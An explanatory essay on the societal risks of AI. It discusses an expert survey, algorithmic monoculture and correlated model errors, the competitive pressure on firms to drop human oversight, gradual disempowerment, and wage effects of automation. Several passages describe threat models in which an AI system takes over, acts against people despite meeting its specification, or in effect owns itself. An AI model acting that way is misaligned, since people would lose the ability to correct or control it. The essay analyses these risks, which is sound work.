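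Loss of human agency did not make the top five for severity or for top concerns, even though 127 experts claimed expertise in it, more than for most other risks. The survey's design may explain part of this. The severity scale had ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, democratic norms and privacy, but none for skills or independent judgement. The five-year horizon is also short for a gradual loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find the thresholds easier to picture for security risks than for slow social change. One expert chose agency as a top concern because it might be neglected over the next five years, when most opportunities to prevent the worst outcomes could arise. The low ranking is therefore weak evidence that the risk is mild in the long run.

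The panel may also have overestimated the probabilities. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other specialists, and Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, which is very pessimistic.

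One participant objected to how the survey measured harm. If a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion, enough to count as a catastrophe under the survey's measure. The participant noted that this could happen even if society as a whole was flourishing. A large total loss therefore does not reliably show that a society is worse off, which is a problem for definitions of societal risk based on outcome alone.

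### Four tests for borderline cases

None of these lists gives a procedure for deciding doubtful cases. The four questions below combine ideas from them but have no official standing.

1. Would the harm persist if every model worked as specified?
2. Would it persist if one firm reformed?
3. Does it change a system that many people depend on?
4. How hard would it be to reverse?

The question about shared systems concerns the outcome and determines whether a risk is societal. The questions about models and firms concern the cause. They narrow Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual to the remedies that model-level and organisational frameworks can offer, so a "yes" to both means that those frameworks will not be enough. Reversibility affects how early people need to act. In the flash crash, every algorithm could have worked as specified and one firm's reform might have changed little, but the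 market recovered, so a society can wait until after such an event to learn from it.

| Case | Persists if models work as specified? | Persists if one firm reforms? | Changes a shared system? | How hard to reverse? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biased hiring tool | Only if the specification is itself unfair | Yes, if many employers use it and the seller does not change it | Only if many employers use it | Easy to replace the tool, harder to repair careers |
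| AI-aided pandemic | Mostly no, if models have to refuse dangerous requests | Yes, if other models give the same help | Yes | Deaths are permanent |
| Data-centre power use | Yes | Yes | Yes, if demand strains the grid or the climate | Easy to cut demand, hard to undo emissions |
| Mass job loss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably hard |
| Single-system takeover | No, if the specification is sound | No, if that firm alone could build the system | Yes | Possibly impossible |

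Bias in the hiring tool becomes a societal risk as the tool spreads. When one employer uses it, the bias is a fault in an application, and rejected applicants can try elsewhere. When most employers use it, they reject the same people, and an employer that drops the tool helps only its own applicants. The company that sells the tool could still fix the bias for everyone, so whether one firm can remove the harm depends on whether that firm sells the tool or uses it. Even the seller may have nothing to correct if the tool does what its customers ordered. The algorithm in Critch and Russell's story predicts arrests, as its users want, and the harm comes from their reliance on its predictions.

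The pandemic and the takeover count as societal risks mainly because of their outcomes. Better safeguards in the models concerned would prevent much of the harm, so model testing suits both. However, a careful developer prevents less harm if a careless competitor sells the same capability.

In the takeover case, a system could follow its specification exactly and still act against people, because its developers may have failed to write down what people actually want. Much of the research on AI alignment is about this problem. It would be circular to assume a perfect specification and then conclude that takeover is impossible.

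Data-centre power use looks structural because even an accurate, harmless model needs electricity, and if one firm used less, its competitors would soon use what it saved. But it is an odd case for AI risk assessment, since energy regulation and carbon pricing can address the demand whether a data centre runs chatbots or stores photographs. The Delphi panel gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic measures, but only 34 of the experts claimed expertise in it, the smallest number for any risk.

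Mass job loss most clearly meets the test on cause, because it could happen even if the models did exactly what their buyers wanted. It is less clear that it would be a harm. If people kept their incomes, their status and their influence over employers and governments, they might welcome the release from work. The tests cannot settle this, because it depends on what people got from their jobs besides pay and whether something else could provide it.

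### Does this stretch "safety" too far?

Someone could accept these distinctions and still object to calling all these effects safety issues. Aviation safety is about preventing crashes, and nobody expects an air accident investigator to study how cheap flights have affected seaside hotels. If AI safety includes unemployment, inequality and electricity bills, almost any complaint about AI becomes a safety complaint. Engineers who know how to test models would have to answer questions about tax and labour law, and they might have less time for the dangers they understand. Worse, they could present one side of a political disagreement as a technical finding.

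The objection also concerns blame. One expert in the study by Saeri and colleagues wrote that chatbot makers should not be responsible for protecting call-centre workers, just as solar-cell makers should not be responsible for lost coal-mining jobs. On this view, the employers who replace their staff are responsible, while governments and unions help those who lose out.

Safety has long included harms that can't be seen in any single use. Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food. The amount in any one meal may be too small to notice, but lead accumulates, and over the years it can damage the mental health of a population. Food regulators therefore control it, and few people would say this stretches the idea of food safety. A country could gradually lose skilled judgement in the same way, through thousands of drafts, each of which an official was right to sign.

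The comparison works less well for jobs. Hardly anyone benefits from lead in food, whereas automation can make services cheaper for millions of people while others lose their wages. People can reasonably disagree about whether the benefit justifies the loss, and a safety team has no special authority to decide. The objection holds in such cases, but the harm is just as large if another department is responsible for it.

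It makes sense to reserve "safety" for harms that are hard to reverse, especially those that weaken people's ability to correct them. A country can argue for decades about how to share the gains from automation, as long as its voters, courts and officials can still change the outcome. If they lose that ability, even people who liked the original arrangement are worse off, because they can no longer change it when it stops suiting them. By this standard, unchecked power and the loss of independent judgement are safety problems. Higher electricity bills and a moderate rise in inequality can still be societal risks, but they belong mainly to environmental and economic policy.

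## How acceptable individual uses add up to social harm

Every benefits office in the earlier example acted sensibly, yet the country lost the ability to check its own system. This kind of result can arise in at least three ways. Competition can push firms into a choice that leaves all of them worse off, many organisations can make the same mistake at once, and institutions can stop needing the people they serve. The worked examples below use invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

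### Competition

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* imagines Hammer Co., a firm whose chief executive has known the workers' families for years and doesn't want to fire anyone. Then a competitor buys "Hammer Bots", which work all night and cost far less than people. Most customers just want the cheapest hammer, so Hammer Co. has to buy the robots or go out of business.

The same pressure applies to the smaller question of whether people should keep checking what AI does. Suppose two hammer makers run their factories with AI, and each decides whether to keep paying for human oversight. The table shows their profits in millions a year.

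| | Firm B keeps oversight | Firm B drops oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Firm A keeps oversight** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| **Firm A drops oversight** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If B keeps oversight, A earns 3 million by keeping it and 4 million by dropping it. If B drops it, A earns 1 million by keeping it and 2 million by dropping it. A therefore earns an extra million by dropping oversight whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both firms drop it and earn 2 million each, although they would have earned 3 million each if both had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Replacing either manager would not help, because the new one would have the same incentives.

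A fine of more than 1 million for dropping oversight would make keeping it the better choice in every case, as would having enough customers who pay extra for supervised production.

Competing year after year can also be enough to stop firms from dropping oversight. Suppose each firm keeps oversight until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. A firm that cheats gains 1 million in the first year and loses 1 million in every later year. Cheating doesn't pay if the firm values next year's profit at more than half of this year's, as most firms do. But this only works if each firm can see what the other is doing, and oversight is easy to fake by paying someone to click "approve" all day. A new competitor could also enter the market without oversight.

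The dilemma disappears if unsupervised AI makes expensive mistakes. Suppose a firm that drops oversight alone earns 2.5 million instead of 4 million. Each firm then does best by copying the other, so both will keep oversight if each trusts the other to keep it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that the original dilemma will eventually be the more realistic case. It argues that AI will come to make better and faster business decisions than people, which would put firms with strict human oversight at a significant disadvantage. This forecast is about more capable systems and could be wrong for work in which errors are costly and hard to spot.

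The table also covers only the two firms. A price war can have the same payoffs, and most people welcome one because hammers get cheaper. Society is harmed only if oversight was protecting someone other than the firms, such as customers who could be hurt by a badly made hammer, or a town that needs people who can run the factory when the AI fails.

In the CBS News article, Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, recommends "strategic friction", which means that companies keep people involved at fixed points in the work. In this game, a firm that adopts strategic friction when its rival does not earns 1 million while the rival earns 4 million, so the idea works best as a rule for the whole industry.

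### Shared errors

Organisations can also cause a large harm together without competing. Suppose 100 public agencies each have a 1% chance that their AI tool fails this year. They can use 100 separate tools that fail independently, or all use the same one.

| | 100 separate tools | One shared tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected number of agencies that fail | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no agency fails | 37% | 99% |
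| Chance that at least ten fail | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

Each agency would assess its own risk at 1% whether the agencies used separate tools or a shared one. The average number of failures is also the same, and a year without any failure is much more likely with the shared tool. But the shared tool creates a 1% chance each year that the whole system fails, which is practically impossible with separate tools.

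This matters if failures do more damage when they happen together. When one agency fails, its neighbours can take over urgent cases unless they have failed too. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the number of failures, so that one failure does 1 unit of damage and ten at once do 100. The average damage is then about 2 units a year with separate tools and 100 with the shared tool. If damage grew only in proportion to the number of failures, the average would be the same for both.

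Researchers study this problem under the name algorithmic monoculture. The best-known result is a 2021 model by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), the model shows that overall welfare can fall when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, even if it is better than any alternative available to each of them. A second employer who uses the same algorithm as the first adds no new information about a candidate, whereas an independent judgement might have caught the first employer's mistake, even if it was less accurate on average.

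### How similar are the mistakes of different models?

Buying from different suppliers would solve the problem if their models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a harder test, mostly with ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

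Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

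Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question what such figures mean. Two students who never met will both do badly on the hardest exam questions, so their shared errors aren't evidence of copying. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the same two sets of answers with a method from exam research that estimates each question's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and some became slightly negative.

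They then showed that this correction can go too far. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the models appeared unrelated because the method counted their shared weaknesses as question difficulty. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the commercial models in the smaller dataset were a monoculture, but they found one in the larger dataset of mostly open models, with models grouped by developer. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any amount of agreement.

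A claimant whom every office refuses is harmed just as much whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on why the models fail. If they fail because they learned from the same data, an office could buy a model trained differently. If the form is hard for any model, changing suppliers won't help, and the office needs a person to read it.

Results for newer models are mixed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 shared wrong answers with each of them more often than chance would predict, but the result for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.7, was based on 12 shared errors and was not statistically significant. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on 62 tasks and found almost no correlation (0.12) between the errors of its two best performers, Claude and Gemini. The weaker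 models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. This is the opposite of the pattern Kim and colleagues found, although a result from two models is not enough to overturn a study of hundreds.

The evidence is clearer when everyone uses the same model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten copies of a model bet on the answers to questions. Their errors had an average correlation of about 0.68, which made the ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, using the formula *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) for *N* agents with correlation *ρ*. As a group they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy (70.2%).

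Correlated mistakes only harm a society if people act on them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average error correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the measure exaggerates how alike the models are because it defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for everyone. Two people who picked random numbers between 40% and 60% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, because both would be too high whenever the event did not happen and too low whenever it did.

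Spiro then checked whether human forecasts on 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT had moved toward the models' answers. The forecasts had moved that way, but no more than he would expect from people learning the truth over time. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models, though a hurried official might have more.

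### Does a shared tool shut people out?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the most common worry about monoculture, that one algorithm could lock the same people out of every job. If there are 100 candidates for 90 jobs, ten people end up without a job however the firms choose. When firms share a ranking, the runner-up at one firm becomes the top candidate at the next, whereas someone whom separate algorithms all rank second can still end up without a job if each firm hires a different favourite.

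Hedden and Raghavan accept a different objection, that a single algorithm wastes information. Several independent algorithms can correct one another's mistakes and are more likely to give unusual candidates a chance. Combining all the algorithms into one could in theory provide the same benefit, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical.

Kim and colleagues tested both sides of the dispute in simulations with real CVs. In one simulation, each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the roughly 0.3% expected if firms picked applicants at random. Some of those rejected everywhere may have been a poor fit for the job.

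When Kim and colleagues instead simulated 60 applicants competing for 30 jobs, the applicants who were hired did best when all firms shared a single model, because the favourites received several offers and could choose the firm they liked most. Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst with a single shared model, because the applicants whom people had rated highest were less likely to get a job. Firms did best when they used the newest model from each AI company. Those models made more similar mistakes than a random selection, but their accuracy mattered more than variety in this case.

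Hedden and Raghavan's main argument depends on a fixed number of places, so it doesn't apply to the benefits offices. If a shared model misreads a common form and every office refuses the people who submit it, nobody else receives the money in their place, so the errors add up.

### Lost dependence

A society can also lose something when its institutions no longer need people, even if every AI system works and no two of them fail together. Kulveit and colleagues call the long-run version of this "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any sudden takeover. They use "alignment" for institutions as well as AI systems, meaning the degree to which something gives people what they want. Their argument has six steps:

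1. Large systems such as economies and governments broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate steering, such as voting or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment comes from the systems' need for human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of alignment weaken.
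4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems influence one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, humans will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues believe that this could be permanent and could even end in extinction.

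Implicit alignment is less familiar. Suppose a hammer factory makes a profit of 100 a day and spends 15 a day on a filter that keeps waste out of the town's river. No law requires the filter, but the workers live in the town and would walk out if the owner switched it off. While people do all the work, a walkout would cost the owner 100 a day, so the filter stays on.

The owner now automates another tenth of the work each year. After eight years people do 20% of the work, a walkout would cost 20 a day, and the filter is still worth paying for. After nine years a walkout would cost only 10, and the owner can save money by switching the filter off. The first eight steps had no effect on the river, and the ninth was no bigger than the others. Someone who judged each step by its effect on the river that year would have approved the first eight.

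*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the same pattern for humanity as a whole, which can lose control through many local decisions to delegate, even though each decision is often rational. It adds that humanity has been resilient because its many parts tend to fail in different ways. If so, replacing people with AI systems that resemble one another would weaken this protection as well as reduce people's leverage.

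### The weakest step

The third step is the weakest because of its claim about explicit alignment. Almost by definition, people lose the leverage of being needed when nobody needs them. It is much less obvious that they also lose their votes, laws and courts. In the factory example, the town could pass a law requiring the filter before the ninth year. The river would then stay clean even though the workers had lost their leverage.

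*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that dependence on AI does not have to end in disempowerment, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. The loss would be permanent only if people lost both their influence and every realistic way of regaining it. The sixth step therefore depends heavily on the third, since people can notice the drift and reverse it if explicit control survives.

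Kulveit and colleagues would answer that explicit control has never had to work alone. Laws depend on officials to enforce them, and governments listen to voters partly because they also need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A factory owner with robots and a large profit could lobby against the filter law, while the town would have little to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues admit that the importance of implicit alignment is hard to see, because no society has ever been without it. That might lead people to underestimate the danger, but it also means that no one can test the claim directly, so the case rests on partial comparisons, such as states that live on oil revenue.

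The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If automation in the factory stopped when people still did 30% of the work, the owner would never have a reason to switch off the filter. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. This intermediate stage may be long, and institutions would still depend on some people during it, though perhaps far fewer.

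### When harms do not add up

**Diverse suppliers** help mainly with shared errors. If the 100 agencies were split equally among ten independent tools, the chance of a total failure would fall from 1% to 1 in 10²⁰, but the chance that at least one tool failed, affecting ten agencies, would rise to almost 10%. Diversity doesn't reduce the other two problems. Two hammer makers can buy AI from different companies and still both drop oversight, and a factory with ten brands of robot needs no more workers than a factory with one.

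Using the same supplier is also less harmful if people copy only superficial things from it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) studied code from Kaggle, a data-science contest website. AI assistants appeared to make code style more uniform, and an arbitrary default setting, the number 42, spread widely. But contestants' overall approaches to the problems remained diverse.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim that language models give strikingly similar answers to creative questions. Part of the similarity arose because the original study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. The paper leaves open whether the broader claim is true.

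According to research reviewed in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), developers could also choose, for many tasks, among models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individual people. Using a variety of models therefore does not always reduce accuracy.

**Slow adoption** gives people time to find a fault before everyone has it. If five of 100 agencies try a tool for six months, they will probably notice an error that appears every week, and the other 95 can wait for the repair. But they will not notice an error that appears only in a recession. Slow adoption can even make dependence harder to see, as in the factory, where nothing happened for eight years.

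Regulation can change the incentives, as the fine did for the hammer makers. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more profit a rule costs firms, the harder they will try to get around it, and that countries that limit AI may fall behind those that don't. So they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps.

Markets can sometimes correct themselves. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* studied a freight market in which AI agents made the shippers' choices. On the first day the agents' choices were extremely similar. Whether they stayed similar depended on the market's institutions, because prices, capacity and ratings responded to those choices. For example, when a popular carrier becomes full or expensive, the next agent has a reason to choose another.

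**Benefits can also grow faster than harms.** A shared tool may be better than anything a single agency could buy. If damage grows only in proportion to the number of failures, any improvement in reliability makes sharing worthwhile. If damage grows with the square of that number, the shared tool has to be about 50 times as reliable as the separate ones to break even. Whether sharing is worthwhile therefore depends on how well a society copes when many agencies fail at once, which can't be measured by testing the tool.

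Benefits and harms can also arrive at different times. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people become richer in absolute terms while their share of economic influence declines. The hammer factory would probably look like a success for most of its automation, because hammers would get cheaper every year and the river would be clean. If the town waited to ask for the filter until the benefits stopped outweighing the harms, it would already have lost the means to insist on it.

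## Work, income and control of the economy

The owner of the hammer factory needed his workers less each year. If this happened across a whole economy, it would probably affect pay first. Economists study this with task models, in which output comes from many separate tasks, each done by people or machines. Staff in a benefits office, for example, open letters, read forms, decide claims and answer the phone. Machines can take over any of these tasks without replacing a whole official.

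### The arithmetic of wages

The labour share is the fraction of national income that pays for human work. In the United States it has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. By definition:

average wage = labour share × output per worker

If the average worker produces $100,000 a year and the labour share is 60%, the average wage is $60,000. The task model explains the labour share. In its simplest form, each task always receives the same fraction of total spending, so the labour share equals the share of tasks that people still do.

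If AI takes over a third of the tasks people still do and the labour share falls from 60% to 40%, output per worker must grow 1.5-fold, from $100,000 to $150,000, to keep the wage at $60,000. If it grows by only 40%, the wage falls to $56,000, although the country is much richer. At 2% growth a year, a 1.5-fold increase takes about 20 years, so workers would take a pay cut if the labour share fell this far in ten years, but not if the fall took 40 years. A further fall from 40% to 20% would require output per worker to double to keep the wage the same.

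Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, drop the assumption of fixed slices. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI that can do every task humans can. In their model, tasks complement one another, so more of one is of little use without the others. An office that reads forms a thousand times faster still has to wait for someone to decide the claims. Work that only people can do becomes a bottleneck, and its price rises. For a moderate degree of complementarity (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), and with the amount of labour set to 1, their formula reduces to:

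labour share = (1 − *Φ*)² / (*Φ*²/*K* + (1 − *Φ*)²)

*Φ* is the share of tasks that machines can do, and *K* is the amount of capital, such as machines and computers. The table applies their model to an economy with ten times as much capital as labour. Output and wages equal 1 when people do all the tasks.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Labour share | Average wage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
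| 0% | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 91% | 3.3 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 65% | 4.7 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 38% | 3.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 11% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 11.0 | 9% | 1.0 |

Workers do very well for most of the transition to automation. But wages fall as the share of tasks automated rises from 70% to 80%, because output grows only 1.3-fold and would have to grow 1.7-fold to offset the drop in the labour share. By this stage workers are crowding into fewer tasks. Beyond about 91%, the formula no longer applies because the remaining human tasks cannot occupy everyone. Some people then compete directly with machines, and wages drop to the cost of using a machine for the same work. This is the same wage people had before any automation, although the economy is now 11 times as large.

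If tasks depend more strongly on one another, wages fall later and more steeply. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85%.

### Four scenarios for wages

The table assumes a fixed amount of capital. In practice, automation makes capital more profitable, so people build more of it, and the extra machines raise the value of the work that only people can do. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios for this.

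| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | More tasks every year, but never all | They keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within five years | They collapse much sooner |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, but some always need people | They collapse, then recover as investment catches up |

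The periods of 20 and five years are assumptions taken from a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. Korinek's summary of the model, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), points out that wages can collapse before full automation, so they may not be safe even while people still do essential work.

Future wages depend largely on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. Korinek and Suh suggest that there may be one, because the brain has finite computing capacity. If there is no limit, and enough hard tasks always remain, wages can rise forever. A society could also choose to reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, after machines can do them. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even when full automation was technically possible.

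New technologies have repeatedly created new occupations, which is another reason for hope. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine old mental operations. A "prompt engineer", who writes instructions for AI models, has to define a goal, write a request, read the answer and judge it. If machines can perform all these operations, they can do the new job too. This is an assumption about what work consists of, and it is not tested in the model.

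The model also treats the country as one household that owns all the labour and capital. When wages collapse in an AGI scenario, the household's total income still grows because its income from machines rises by more than its wages fall. A nurse who owns no shares would have only the reduced wage. Korinek and Suh examine differences in skill separately, and find that automation could leave a shrinking group of "superstar" workers with ever higher pay while most people's work loses much of its value.

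### Wages after AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies the long run, in which AI can do any job given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. He calls work that is essential for growth "bottleneck" work and the rest "supplementary". Energy and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. In his model, machines eventually work on every bottleneck, with or without people. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human because computing power is worth more elsewhere.

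People still earn wages because each hour they work saves some compute, but the cost of that compute limits their pay. If the computers that could do an accountant's job rent for $30,000 a year, an employer has no reason to pay her more than that. The economy could then grow tenfold without raising her pay. Compute keeps growing and the workforce does not, so labour's share of income approaches zero even though wages don't.

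Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second, and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. On this comparison, labour's share of income would not collapse soon. But the comparison may be misleading, because a machine might need far less computation than a whole brain to do someone's job.

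Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than before AI. Suppose 1% of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as they used to. In an economy that already uses its resources efficiently, this move could not raise total output. These workers must therefore have been adding at least as much to output before the move as they could produce in the zone, and in a competitive market their wages would reflect that.

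This argument assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. If the people in the zone also need land and energy, they have to bid against AI companies for them. Restrepo thinks this problem is limited, because AI would help expand the supply of both. His argument also starts from an economy with no compute, so wages could still end up below a later peak, as in the table above.

Individual workers can lose income even if total wages rise. When AI learns the last task that only a particular group could do, that group loses the extra pay it earned because its skills were scarce. If a shortage of compute limits how fast automation proceeds, wages adjust gradually and their total keeps rising. If the speed depends on new algorithms instead, firms may automate a task as soon as a method works, and wages can drop suddenly.

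### What comparative advantage guarantees

People sometimes answer such worries with comparative advantage, the principle the economist David Ricardo used to explain trade. Two parties can gain from trading even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on the work for which it gives up the least other output.

Suppose an AI system can write 20 reports or draw 10 garden plans in an hour, while a person can write one report or draw one plan. In the time it takes to draw one plan, the system could write two reports, but the person could write only one. It therefore makes sense for the person to draw plans while the system writes reports.

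Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the person will earn enough to live on. If the system rents for $10 an hour and can draw a plan for $1, nobody will pay her more than $1 for the hour she takes to draw one. She can't live on that if she needs $15 an hour for food and rent. She may not even find work at $1, because an employer who also has to spend $2 an hour on her desk, insurance and supervision would lose money by hiring her.

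The result is very different if AI systems are scarce. If demand for their work raises their rental price to $1,000 an hour, a garden plan costs $100, and the person can earn up to $100 for one. Comparative advantage could therefore support good wages as long as compute remains expensive enough. Restrepo's model allows for this, but he notes that the two sides need not specialise completely. A trading partner that is much larger than the other can produce both goods, and its costs then set the price of both.

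### Losing income and losing influence

A country could replace lost wages with dividends or public payments, but people would then depend on whoever paid them. The payments would let people keep buying things but would not restore the influence they had over the economy as workers.

People's influence as consumers would also depend on their share of total spending. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of US output. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output and people buy 70 of them. Decades later, it produces 1,000 and people buy 140. They can buy twice as much, but their share has fallen to 14%, so most businesses earn their money from other buyers. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of relative disempowerment.

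Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is rich overall. In the example, if automated firms bid for land and energy until everything people buy costs three times as much, people's 140 would buy only what 47 used to, a third less than they had at the start. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a second route, in which firms stop maintaining the supply chains that people need because serving machines is more profitable.

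The machines' owners would presumably spend the remaining 860, since machines don't buy things for their own enjoyment. If a few people own most of the compute and decide what it does, they control the economy. That would be a concentration of power, which is different from humanity as a whole losing control.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that people may hand investment decisions to AI systems that work too fast and on too large a scale to supervise, and that some systems may in effect own themselves. Owners would lose control only if they could no longer tell whether the investments served them, or could no longer withdraw their money. Delegation alone doesn't show this, since savers already use fund managers and can take their money back. The argument is about the future, and there is no direct evidence for it yet.

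One of their mechanisms could begin much earlier. If firms and individuals expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to provide or seek training for it, so the first effects might appear among people at the start of their careers.

### Young workers in 2026

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI could plausibly help with or do. Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the others. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

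The 19% gap arose because firms hired fewer beginners in exposed occupations, not because 19% of young workers lost their jobs. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell. Total employment in the age group fell by only about 2%, and the study found no widespread job loss across the economy.

The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers. Freelance markets showed a similar split earlier. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, demand for writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. Base pay hardly changed in the payroll data, but those figures leave out bonuses and shares.

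In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the main US household survey to look for an effect on unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market. Their unemployment rate was 7.3%, within the 6.3% to 7.8% range of the previous four summers (Infobae, *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora*, 2026). It had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking made the rate almost two percentage points higher, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase.

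Both studies could be right. A graduate who wanted to become a programmer but took a warehouse job would add to the gap in the payroll data without being unemployed. The payroll study can detect young people moving out of exposed occupations, while the household survey shows whether they find any work. The survey has few respondents in each combination of age and occupation, so it could miss a moderate effect. Comparing 2026 with the previous four summers could also miss harm that built up gradually over that period.

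The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 percentage points in this sample. In a national census survey, the gap was about two points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The cause is also uncertain. In a sample going back to 2018, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees halves this to nine points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves eight points, which could be due to chance. But education may be part of how AI affects jobs, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education could remove some of the effect the researchers want to measure.

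Some of the decline was also a return to normal after the pandemic. Exposed occupations did unusually well until mid-2020, and 13 of the roughly 30 points they have lost since then only reversed that boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Remote work could produce a similar pattern, because beginners need more supervision and learn more slowly away from their colleagues. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. Jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones that AI might affect (the correlation between the two measures is 0.77). Each measure on its own predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025.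 When Lambert and Schindler analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

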